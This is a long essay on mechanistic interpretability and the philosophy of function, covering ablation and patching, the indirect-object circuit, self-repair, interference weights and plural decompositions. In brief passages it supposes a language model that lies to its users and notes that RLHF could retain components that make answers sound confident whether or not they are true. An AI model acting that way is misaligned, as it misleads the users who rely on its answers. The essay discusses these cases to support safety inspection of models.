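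Craver and colleagues describe two sorts of component that can fail the test: parts with a backup, such as the left kidney in Cummins's example, and fixed supports. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, is a fixed support. It is necessary for riding, but it doesn't change as the rider pedals, and stimulating it doesn't drive the bicycle. Neural networks have similar parts of both sorts.

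### The same experiments on a network

For a language model, ψ_in is a prompt and ψ_out is the logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Researchers can read every activation in between and set any of them to any value, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

The top-down experiment is to vary the prompt and record activations. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the prompt from the activations. A successful probe is weak evidence of a role, because it can find information that no later layer uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes this point with the example of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would not be using the word for anything.

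Ablation is the inhibitory bottom-up experiment. Researchers remove or neutralise a component while the model processes a prompt, then measure the change in output. Activation patching is more specific because it replaces an activation with the one that the same component had on another prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which calls for "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". The score is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Let it be 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. A researcher runs the clean prompt again with one head's activation taken from the corrupted run, and the score falls to 1. The normalised patching effect is

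effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted) = (4 − 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

Changing this head alone therefore moves the model halfway from one answer to the other. An effect of 0 would mean the patch made no difference, and an effect of 1 would mean it reproduced the whole change.

Researchers can also insert a clean activation into the corrupted run and measure how much of the clean score returns. This is closer to stimulating the neuron, and it can give a different result. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Corrupting just one has an effect of 0, because the other still produces "Mary", as with the kidneys. Restoring just one in the corrupted run recovers the full score, an effect of 1. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that the other direction would find.

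### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating an activation means replacing it with another value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another prompt, often chosen at random.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that was otherwise identical. If a component has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v gives a dose of

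λ = 2(m − v) / Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The normal activation has a dose of 1 and the partner's activation a dose of −1. At the midpoint, where the activation favours neither answer, the dose is 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2 and Δ = −2. The three methods then do quite different things:

- Zero ablation gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, which is twice as far past neutral as the false statement would take it.
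- Mean ablation, if the average is 2.5, gives a dose of 0.5 and leaves half the signal in place.
- Resample ablation gives −1 if the other prompt happens to produce an activation of 1, and leaves the neuron unchanged if it produces 3.

The dose also varies between pairs. If another pair has activations of 3 and 2.8, the same average of 2.5 gives a dose of −4. An experimenter who reports the effect of "removing" the neuron has therefore averaged over interventions of different sizes and sometimes opposite signs. Doses outside the range from −1 to 1 also put the neuron at values that neither statement produces, so, like stimulating ALML until it dies, they are likely to violate the matching condition.

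Zero ablation and mean ablation also treat constant outputs differently. Later components may rely on an output that is nearly the same for every prompt. Zero ablation removes this output and may break the model, whereas mean ablation keeps it. A large effect under zero ablation alone may therefore show only that the model needs the component's usual output, not that the component carries task-specific information.

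### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the first attempts to explain a natural language ability of a transformer from input to output. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, identifies the indirect object, the person who receives something. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm for this task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 heads, in seven classes, carry out something like this.

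They worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching, which replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes. By patching just the direct route from each head to the logits, they found the heads that write the answer. They then looked for heads that influence those, and so on. For each class, they also ran tests of the specific role they had in mind:

| Class of heads | Proposed role | Main test of the role |
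|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | The input name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name movers | Attend to names and make them less likely | The same test with the output reversed gave 98% |
| S-inhibition | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John" |
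| Duplicate-token | Detect that "John" has occurred before | On random tokens, they attended to earlier copies of the current token |
| Induction | Detect the same thing by attending to the token after the first "John" | They matched prefixes and copied on random tokens |
| Previous-token | Supply the record that the induction heads need | Patching their route to the induction heads' keys affected the answer |
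| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing | They appeared when the team removed the name movers and repeated the search |

Some of this evidence is strong. For instance, Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads receive the name "John" or only its position. When they patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the position differed, the score dropped at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When only the name differed, it dropped less than 8 per cent as much. The duplicate-token and induction heads must therefore pass on mainly the position. Other evidence is weaker. The team had no time to check the weights of the duplicate-token heads, and they did not study the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task without those layers.

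Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. It kept 87 per cent of the original score when they mean-ablated everything outside it, but a circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and can use either one. Each would achieve the full score alone, so testing one would not reveal the other. They therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and compared the results. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one class, gave similar results in both. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score. Something outside the circuit's 26 heads was evidently contributing, at least when some of those heads were removed. The adversarial masks in VPD rely on a similar search for the worst case.

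Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. When an extra sentence mentioned Mary again before John gave the drink, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

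Most surprisingly, when the team removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, called backup heads, now wrote the answer. Of the eight strongest backup heads, four had looked much like name movers before the ablation, while others had attended equally to both names or mainly to John. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts.

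### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let everything after it respond.

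For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. Later layers changed in ways that partly made up for the loss, which is called self-repair. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which push down the leading answer in the intact model, compensated by pushing it down less.

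At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If a layer there contributes 10 to the logit directly, ablating it lowers the logit by only about 3:

total effect = 10 − 0.7 × 10 = 3

A researcher who knew only the total effect would credit the layer with less than a third of what it does in the intact model. So a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the more important a component is, the more likely the network is to withstand its removal. The same problem affects automated searches that rank components by total effect, although they can still detect some effect because compensation was usually incomplete. Self-repair also makes it harder to tell which part is responsible for an answer, since the layer that produces it in the intact model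 can differ from the layers that produce it after the ablation.

It is unclear why a network would learn to keep working after damage that never occurs in use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks components, and that a network with some redundancy therefore learns better.

### What later experiments found

Ahmad and colleagues argue that, despite its name, "self-repair" does not involve a network detecting damage and responding to it. Their evidence comes from varying the strength of the intervention in small steps, whereas earlier studies ablated each component only once. In each of four models with between seven and nine billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then weakened or reversed the signal in these neurons and measured what later components contributed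 to the verdict.

If the later components were spares that switch on in an emergency, they would stay at their usual level until the signal fell below some threshold. Instead, their contributions changed roughly in a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral, and γ is a fixed slope. For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, where λ = 1, which opposes the verdict. It contributes 1 when the core is neutral and 4 when the signal is reversed. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would think the component had changed its behaviour to compensate for the ablation, although it follows the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight.

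Of 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, although another smooth curve might have done so too. The relation did not hold beyond the range of normal activations. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the indirect-object circuit again, where their intervention could affect ten heads. Seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. On this account, the backup name movers respond to the name movers' output all the time, not only when the name movers fail. That output suppresses them until it is removed.

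This explanation covers one kind of task at a single answer position, plus part of one circuit, and may be incomplete. According to Ahmad and colleagues, an earlier study by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the network's rescaling steps and concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. In Ahmad and colleagues' own experiments, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports mixed results. As the researchers removed ten heads from the model Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and the suppression of copied tokens faded, which fits a gradual release. But when they cut only the direct input from the removed heads to selected backup heads, the backup heads hardly responded, so at least some of what the backup heads react to must arrive by another route.

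Researchers can now look for backups systematically. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a method published in July 2026, ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows after the main heads are removed. Suppose ablating a head lowers the score by 0.1 in the intact model and by 1.5 after the name movers have been removed. The increase of 1.4 suggests that the head is a backup, whereas ablating an irrelevant head would lower the score by about 0.1 in both cases. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that measuring single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish backups from irrelevant heads. The method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 small, and the researchers also applied it to eight models of other types. It requires a list of main heads, so it can't find the backups of a component that nobody has identified.

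### What damage shows about function

Ablation can also mislead when the effect is large. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscientists' methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already fully understood. They had it run three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. Such a transistor might help to add two numbers, and one game might rely on that addition where another does not. Someone using the logic of a simple lesion study would wrongly conclude that the transistor's function is to run that one game, such as *Donkey Kong*.

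The experiment correctly showed that the game depended on the transistor, but it could not provide an isolated description of the transistor, in Craver's sense. That requires varying the signals that enter the transistor and checking that it responds to them in the same way when the chip runs something else.

Similarly, damaging the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit makes GPT-2 small worse at choosing "Mary", but these heads respond to any repeated sequence, so "indirect-object heads" would be the wrong name for them. In the sentence about Mary and John, later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John", a use not included in earlier descriptions of induction heads. Wang and colleagues could recognise these heads as induction heads only because they also tested them on random tokens. They did not determine how the heads produce the pointer.

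## Telling a part's function from its by-products

Stopping a heart ends both its pumping and its thumping noise. On Cummins's account, either can be the heart's function, depending on which of the body's capacities we want to explain. But biologists usually distinguish a part's function from its side effects, and a working part from a malfunctioning one. Critics say that Cummins's account supports neither distinction.

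### Broken parts

Karen Neander's example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a heart too malformed to pump. Doctors still call it a heart and say it is failing to do its job. Under Cummins's definition, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so this heart doesn't have the function of pumping and can't be failing at it. Cummins accepts that result. Davies goes further and holds that natural traits never malfunction. He thinks we call the heart defective only because hearts that look like it have led us to expect pumping.

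Valerie Hardcastle made the same charge in 1999. According to Craver, she objected that Cummins considers only how a system actually behaves and therefore misdescribes broken things. Craver replies that doctors can recognise a broken kidney as a kidney without seeing it filter, by its position in the torso, its connections to the renal vein and artery, and its roughly normal shape, colour and internal structure. They can then judge it against what kidneys generally do in that type of system, or what people would prefer them to do.

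This reply only partly works for neural networks. Researchers identify induction heads by their prefix matching and copying, so a head that stopped doing both would no longer count as an induction head, even a broken one. Position can't identify the head across models, because networks trained from different random weights can develop induction heads in different places. Within a single model, though, a researcher can track a head by its position and say that it has changed if it copied tokens before fine-tuning and no longer does. But fine-tuning may have given the head a different job, and under Craver's standard of what parts "generally" or "preferably" do, the researcher must still decide whether to call it broken.

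Garson (2013), in *The Functional Sense of Mechanism*, objects to letting interests determine a part's function. Suppose hostile aliens plan to kill everyone with a toxic gas that the lungs readily absorb. Relative to the aliens' goals, the function of human lungs would be to deposit poison in the blood. Garson adds that scientists who develop pesticides write about poisons that disrupt a pest's normal functions, not about pests as mechanisms for absorbing poison. He quotes only a couple of articles, which is weak evidence of how the whole field writes.

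### Functions as past selection

The main rival theory starts from the fact that statements about functions often seem to explain why something exists. Saying that a honeybee's stinger has the function of protecting the colony seems to explain why honeybees have stingers. This is puzzling because a stinger has to exist before it can protect anything. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, credits the biologist Francisco Ayala with a concise solution in 1970. Earlier stingers protected earlier colonies, and natural selection favoured bees with stingers, so bees have them now.

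Larry Wright's 1973 version defined a thing's function, roughly, as a past consequence of it that helps to explain why it is still there. Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a laboratory hose that leaks poisonous gas. The gas knocks out any scientist who tries to mend the hose, so the leak persists. The leak's function would then be to knock out scientists. Neander and Ruth Millikan independently avoided this result by requiring selection, which Wright's version didn't mention. On their accounts, a trait's function is the effect for which it was selected, so the leak has no function because it wasn't selected over other leaks for knocking people out.

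This selected-effect theory supports both of the biologists' distinctions. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they made noise, so the noise is a side effect. A malformed heart still has the function of pumping, even if its present structure prevents it from doing so, because its function comes from its history.

In Garson's functional sense of "mechanism", a system is a mechanism for an activity only if that activity is its function. On this view, a dolphin's fin can catch in a net, but it isn't a mechanism for entangling dolphins. There is also no mechanism for heart disease, which results when the mechanism for circulating blood breaks down. Craver, by contrast, allows mechanisms for diseases. Garson accepts that scientists also use "mechanism" in other senses, and he allows several theories of function, including ones based on design or on current contributions to survival.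 He excludes only the role theory, because it lets almost any activity be a function.

He thinks his sense is useful because a body can fail in many more ways than it can work. Anencephaly and spina bifida both occur when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, doesn't fold properly. A researcher who treats both as breakdowns of a single folding mechanism, rather than looking for a separate mechanism for each, can also predict what happens if folding fails somewhere else.

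To apply Garson's sense of "mechanism" to a language model that lies to its users, researchers would have to ask whether lying is the function of anything in the model. There might be a mechanism for lying if training rewarded the lies, but otherwise the lies might result from a breakdown in a mechanism for something else, such as recalling facts. The two cases could need different remedies, but researchers can tell them apart only if there is some way for parts of a network to acquire functions.

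### Whether training selects

Evolution did not produce a transformer's attention heads, so the selection would have to come from training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, and that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) draws a similar parallel, in which the random initial weights supply the variation and gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others.

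Gradient descent changes each weight by a small amount at every step:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The slope is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. A weight that is large after training usually grew because increasing it lowered the loss. Its current value therefore depends on its past effects, which is all that Wright's account requires.

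Selection in the usual sense also needs alternatives that lose. One objection to counting gradient descent as selection is that natural selection works on random variation, whereas the gradient directs each change. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) replies that counting it as selection does little harm, since animal breeders also control variation in the offspring. But breeders choose among existing animals, while gradient descent calculates a helpful change to a single network and makes it, without building a range of networks and discarding the worse ones.

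Garson defines a function as an activity that contributed to a trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a biological population. Retention is enough, so a connection between nerve cells can acquire a function without being copied. In what he calls neural selection, the brain typically forms a surplus of connections and then eliminates some through competition. In neural construction, a connection grows stronger because it is often active, without having to outcompete another. Garson denies that construction alone confers functions, because almost every connection that depends on activity reinforces itself. Counting construction would therefore bring back the problem of the leaking hose.

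Ordinary gradient descent looks more like construction, because it adjusts every weight and removes none. The word "biological" in the definition would also exclude networks, although Garson later drops it and suggests that even some social institutions may have functions. He still requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. He added this condition because hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet their hardness has no function. Critics replied that rocks tumbling down a mountain wear one another down and so meet the condition, and Garson concedes that his theory needs revision.

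Parts of a network affect one another during training. If one attention head already makes the right token very likely, little error remains at that position, so gradient descent does less to strengthen another head that would do the same. This resembles competition, but the second head stays in the network and may develop another use.

Some training methods involve more obvious competition. In Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers, for example, weights competed for a limited number of places in each matrix. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) models the removal of parameters as selection. Each group of parameters has a fitness that reflects its contribution to learning, and groups with low fitness shrink until they are removed.

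Millikan's theory gives another way to assign functions, one that doesn't require competition inside the network. If something has a function and performs it by producing other things, those things can inherit a "derived" function. For example, a chameleon's skin has the function of camouflaging it, so a colour pattern that no chameleon has produced before has that function too. Engineers design training procedures to produce weights that lower the loss, so a circuit could derive the function of lowering the loss from the procedure that produced it. Garson objects that it can be hard to tell which mechanism a brain area derives its function from. This is less of a problem for a network, because its developers know how they trained it.

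However, the derived function is very general. "Lowers the loss" describes both a grammar circuit and an arithmetic circuit, and explaining how each one lowers it requires analyzing its role.

### Which function training confers

The loss also changes between stages of training. Philosophers have examined the consequences of this mainly to decide whether a model's internal states represent the world. On some theories, what a state represents depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can stabilise a behaviour in a way that determines what counts as success.

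In pre-training, success means predicting the next token in a text, whether or not the text is true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) notes that it is arguably hard to find a function directed at the world at this stage. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can provide the connection to the world that meaning requires. When raters judge whether an answer is true, training favours answers that match the facts. But RLHF directly rewards the raters' approval. If raters prefer confident answers, training could retain a component because it makes answers sound more confident, whether or not they are true.

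Later training can also change what an existing part is for. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once children played with it. Functions from different stages may conflict. Garson's example is the brain's reward system, which evolved to pursue things like food and sex but can acquire, through learning, the function of pursuing cocaine. Similarly, pre-training might favour one component for continuing a dangerous recipe, and fine-tuning might favour another for producing a refusal. On a selected-effect theory, both components would be working properly.

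### Interference weights in a small transformer

Researchers can sometimes measure whether a part serves the training objective. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer. They then multiplied the matrices along each route through the network to get "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one unit (an input token, position, feature or output token) on another. Giving every pair its own weight expanded the model's parameters to about 331 million virtual weights.

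The model has 4,096 possible tokens, so nearly 17 million of these virtual weights run directly from an input token to an output token. They are all computed from only about 2.1 million trained numbers, because they all pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Changing one virtual weight during training therefore tends to change others. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with the output token "T" in the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated token in the direction (0.8, 0.6). If training moves the vector for "IN" by (1, 0) to make "T" more likely, the unrelated token's score also rises, by 0.8. Turner and colleagues call virtual weights "interference weights" when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

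The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The model still predicts "E" because other routes lower the score of "utions" and every route gives "E" a fairly high score.

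The team scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For a weight w that acts directly on an output token,

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the token is the correct one]

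Here s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the output token. The same weight can score very differently in different contexts. With w = 2 and s = 1, single predictions give the following values:

| Probability of the output token | Correct next token? | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | No | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |
| 0.01 | No | 0.02 | −0.009 |
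| 0.3 | Yes | 0.42 | 1.70 |

A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the rest of the network keeps its output token improbable. For example, the large weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective of these is the weight to "T", followed by the weight to "E".

Large weights can be a helpful guide to a feature's function. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text point to the first bytes of Chinese characters. But in another feature, which responds mainly to line breaks, the largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, and a second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, almost cancels them. Someone who looked only at the largest positive weights might wrongly conclude that this feature detects position.

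In a sample of 1,111 weights, Turner and colleagues found that the most effective ones were all helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mixture of helpful and harmful. Among the weights from "IN" to output tokens, effectiveness varied continuously, so any cut-off between effective and ineffective weights is partly arbitrary.

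They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 per cent raised the original model's loss of 3.38 nats by about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. But in a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. The team still found tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model when they counted only those whose helpfulness was statistically clear. They suspect that dividing the model into different units would give a simpler account. Helpfulness also takes a lot of computation to measure, and neither measure scales well to the largest models.

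### How the measures relate to the theories

Effectiveness resembles a role function, where the capacity to be explained is the model's output, so it counts any contribution, good or bad. Helpfulness is closer to a selected-effect function, because it tracks the quantity that training reduced. By that standard, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is a by-product, like the sound a heart makes. It exists because it shares trained numbers with useful weights, not because it ever improved a prediction.

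Effectiveness only loosely matches role function, and helpfulness only loosely matches selected effect. A role function belongs to an account of how parts work together, but an effectiveness score is a single number that comes without such an account. Helpfulness describes the finished model, whereas a selected effect occurred in the past. A weight might have lowered the loss early in training and become useless once a better circuit formed, or it might be useful now by accident. Helpfulness is therefore closer to theories that define function by current contributions to survival. It also measures the effect of removing a virtual weight, which can't be done by editing a single trained parameter.

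"Helpful" and "harmful" refer only to the loss on training data. A weight that helps the model continue instructions for making a poison is helpful if the data contains such instructions. A harmful interference weight may only make the model slightly less certain of a spelling.

### By-products as hazards

A safety review that looked only for what training had favoured would miss any danger that arose as a by-product. The aliens who plan to poison the atmosphere may be wrong about what lungs are for, but anyone designing gas masks needs their knowledge of how lungs take up gas. An inspector likewise has to ask about role functions, that is, which parts of a model contribute to a harmful behaviour, whether or not training ever rewarded it. Turner and colleagues didn't look for by-products that cause dangerous behaviour, and their harmful weights only made predictions worse.

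Even effectiveness can miss a hazard, because it is averaged over ordinary text. Suppose a weight has an effectiveness of 0.1 nats on one token in a billion and none on any other. Its average score is 10⁻¹⁰, just below the cut-off of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ that the team used to remove 70 per cent of the weights. If that token were the start of a dangerous instruction, the weight would matter a great deal, yet pruning would remove it and the model would still predict ordinary text almost as well. An inspector would have to measure effectiveness on the inputs where the danger arises.

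A part's history is still useful after an inspector has found its role. If training rewarded the dangerous effect, more training of the same kind is likely to preserve it or bring it back. If the effect is a by-product, developers may be able to remove it without losing what training favoured, unless the two share weights as closely as "utions" and "T" might. Garson's *How to be a function pluralist* argues that several concepts of function belong within a single discipline, and rejects the idea that each discipline should have its own theory. Safety research seems to be such a discipline, since the same inspector needs one concept to find a dangerous part and the other to predict what further training will do to it.

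## Whether there is one correct decomposition

Different methods divide the same model into different parts. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the activations, while VPD finds pieces of the weights. A larger dictionary or different training data also changes the parts found. An inspector looking for a hazardous component needs to know whether these decompositions conflict and, if they do, whether one of them is right.

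### True parts or useful parts

Many interpretability researchers write as if each network had one correct decomposition. Williams and colleagues cite reviews that refer to "ground truth network features" or to carving networks at their joints, and they call this assumption the "One True Decomposition". They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that cut across one another, each suited to a different aim. On this view, a decomposition is good to the extent that it helps someone understand causes, make predictions and intervene for a particular purpose, so the best one for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

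Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are closer to the view that true parts can be found. They define a model's "ur-explanation" as the idealised account of how it computes its outputs from the structures it has learned, and they argue that each model has only one. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer match the model's own, so getting the outputs right isn't enough. This excludes plausible explanations unrelated to the model's internals. But matching the activations does not settle how to divide them. The activation vector (1, 1) could be the sum of two parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), or a single part with its own direction.

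Pluralism is easiest to accept when explanations have different purposes. A chemist's account of a cell doesn't compete with a physiologist's account of the organ that contains it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examine the harder case of two explanations that have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way. They call such explanations incompatible if the two propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

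### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder or transcoder on the same model, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. They call this feature splitting, and the training objective encourages it. Suppose a feature for legal language has the direction (1, 0), while contracts produce the activation vector (1, 0.3) and court judgments produce (1, −0.3). The broad feature reconstructs each vector with a squared error of 0.09. A larger dictionary can have separate directions for contracts and judgments, which removes the error and still needs only one active feature per text. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in the extreme case a transcoder could give every training example its own feature. It would then have memorised the data without finding any general patterns.

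For this reason, they treat splitting as a failure. The narrow features may correspond to nothing in the original model's computation. Williams and colleagues answer that splitting is a problem only if one expects a single correct list of features. Otherwise, choosing the dictionary size is like choosing whether to sort animals into birds and mammals or into finches, gulls and bats.

The right reading probably varies from case to case. If later layers process contracts and judgments differently, both the broad feature and the narrow ones describe something the model uses. Otherwise, the distinction doesn't affect what the model does. Researchers could check by replacing one narrow feature with the other and seeing whether the output changes.

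VPD should prevent splitting, because its masks would switch on several narrow copies of a part at once and ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their 67-million-parameter model by varying the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with little change in sparsity or accuracy. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

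This is good evidence against runaway splitting in that model. But a stable count does not show that every run found the same subcomponents, and VPD's best division still depends on the data. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that calling such parts a network's "ground truth" mechanisms assumes that networks outside toy examples have such mechanisms.

### Causal abstraction

Realists and pluralists both appeal to causal abstraction. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it as a theory of interpretability, building on work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. For a realist, causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Williams and colleagues see it as a formal version of the idea that simple and detailed descriptions of a network can serve different goals.

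The theory treats an algorithm as a small causal model with input, inner and output variables. A mapping links each variable to some part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions. Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and someone proposes that it computes (a + b) + c, with an inner variable s = a + b. The test needs a base input, here (1, 2, 3), and a source input, here (4, 5, 6):

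1. Run the algorithm on the source, which gives s = 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set s to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that are supposed to encode s.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and check whether the output is 12.

If the output is still 6, the swap had no effect. If it is 15, the swap probably carried over the whole source input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

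However, a single test can't establish which algorithm the network uses. If the overwritten activations actually encoded b + c, the network would add 5 + 6 from the source to 1 from the base and also output 12. The source input (4, 5, 7) distinguishes the two possibilities, because swapping in a + b still gives 12 but swapping in b + c gives 13.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is represented. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, therefore requires each variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the formal definition is all-or-nothing, which makes it awkward for explanations that cover only part of what a model does.

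### How many explanations fit a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list the possible circuits and test each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logical steps:

- **Either but not both:** (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
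- **One without the other:** (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The "either but not both" and "one without the other" algorithms give the same outputs but have different parts. Only the first includes a step that detects when both inputs are 1.

The team first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They ran every possible sub-network with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways consistent with their activations, which gives about 45,500 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted, and there were 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

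The circuit counts depend on a weak standard, because a sub-network only has to produce the right outputs when the rest of the network is removed. VPD requires the important parts to keep working alongside any selection of the others, which would probably exclude many of these circuits. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they passed tests on the network's internal states.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the team enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates because the team counted only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal mapping.

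Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations each, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less unused capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so results from a network that learned only XOR may exaggerate the problem. But the team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

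### Evidence from language models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for alternatives to one they have found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

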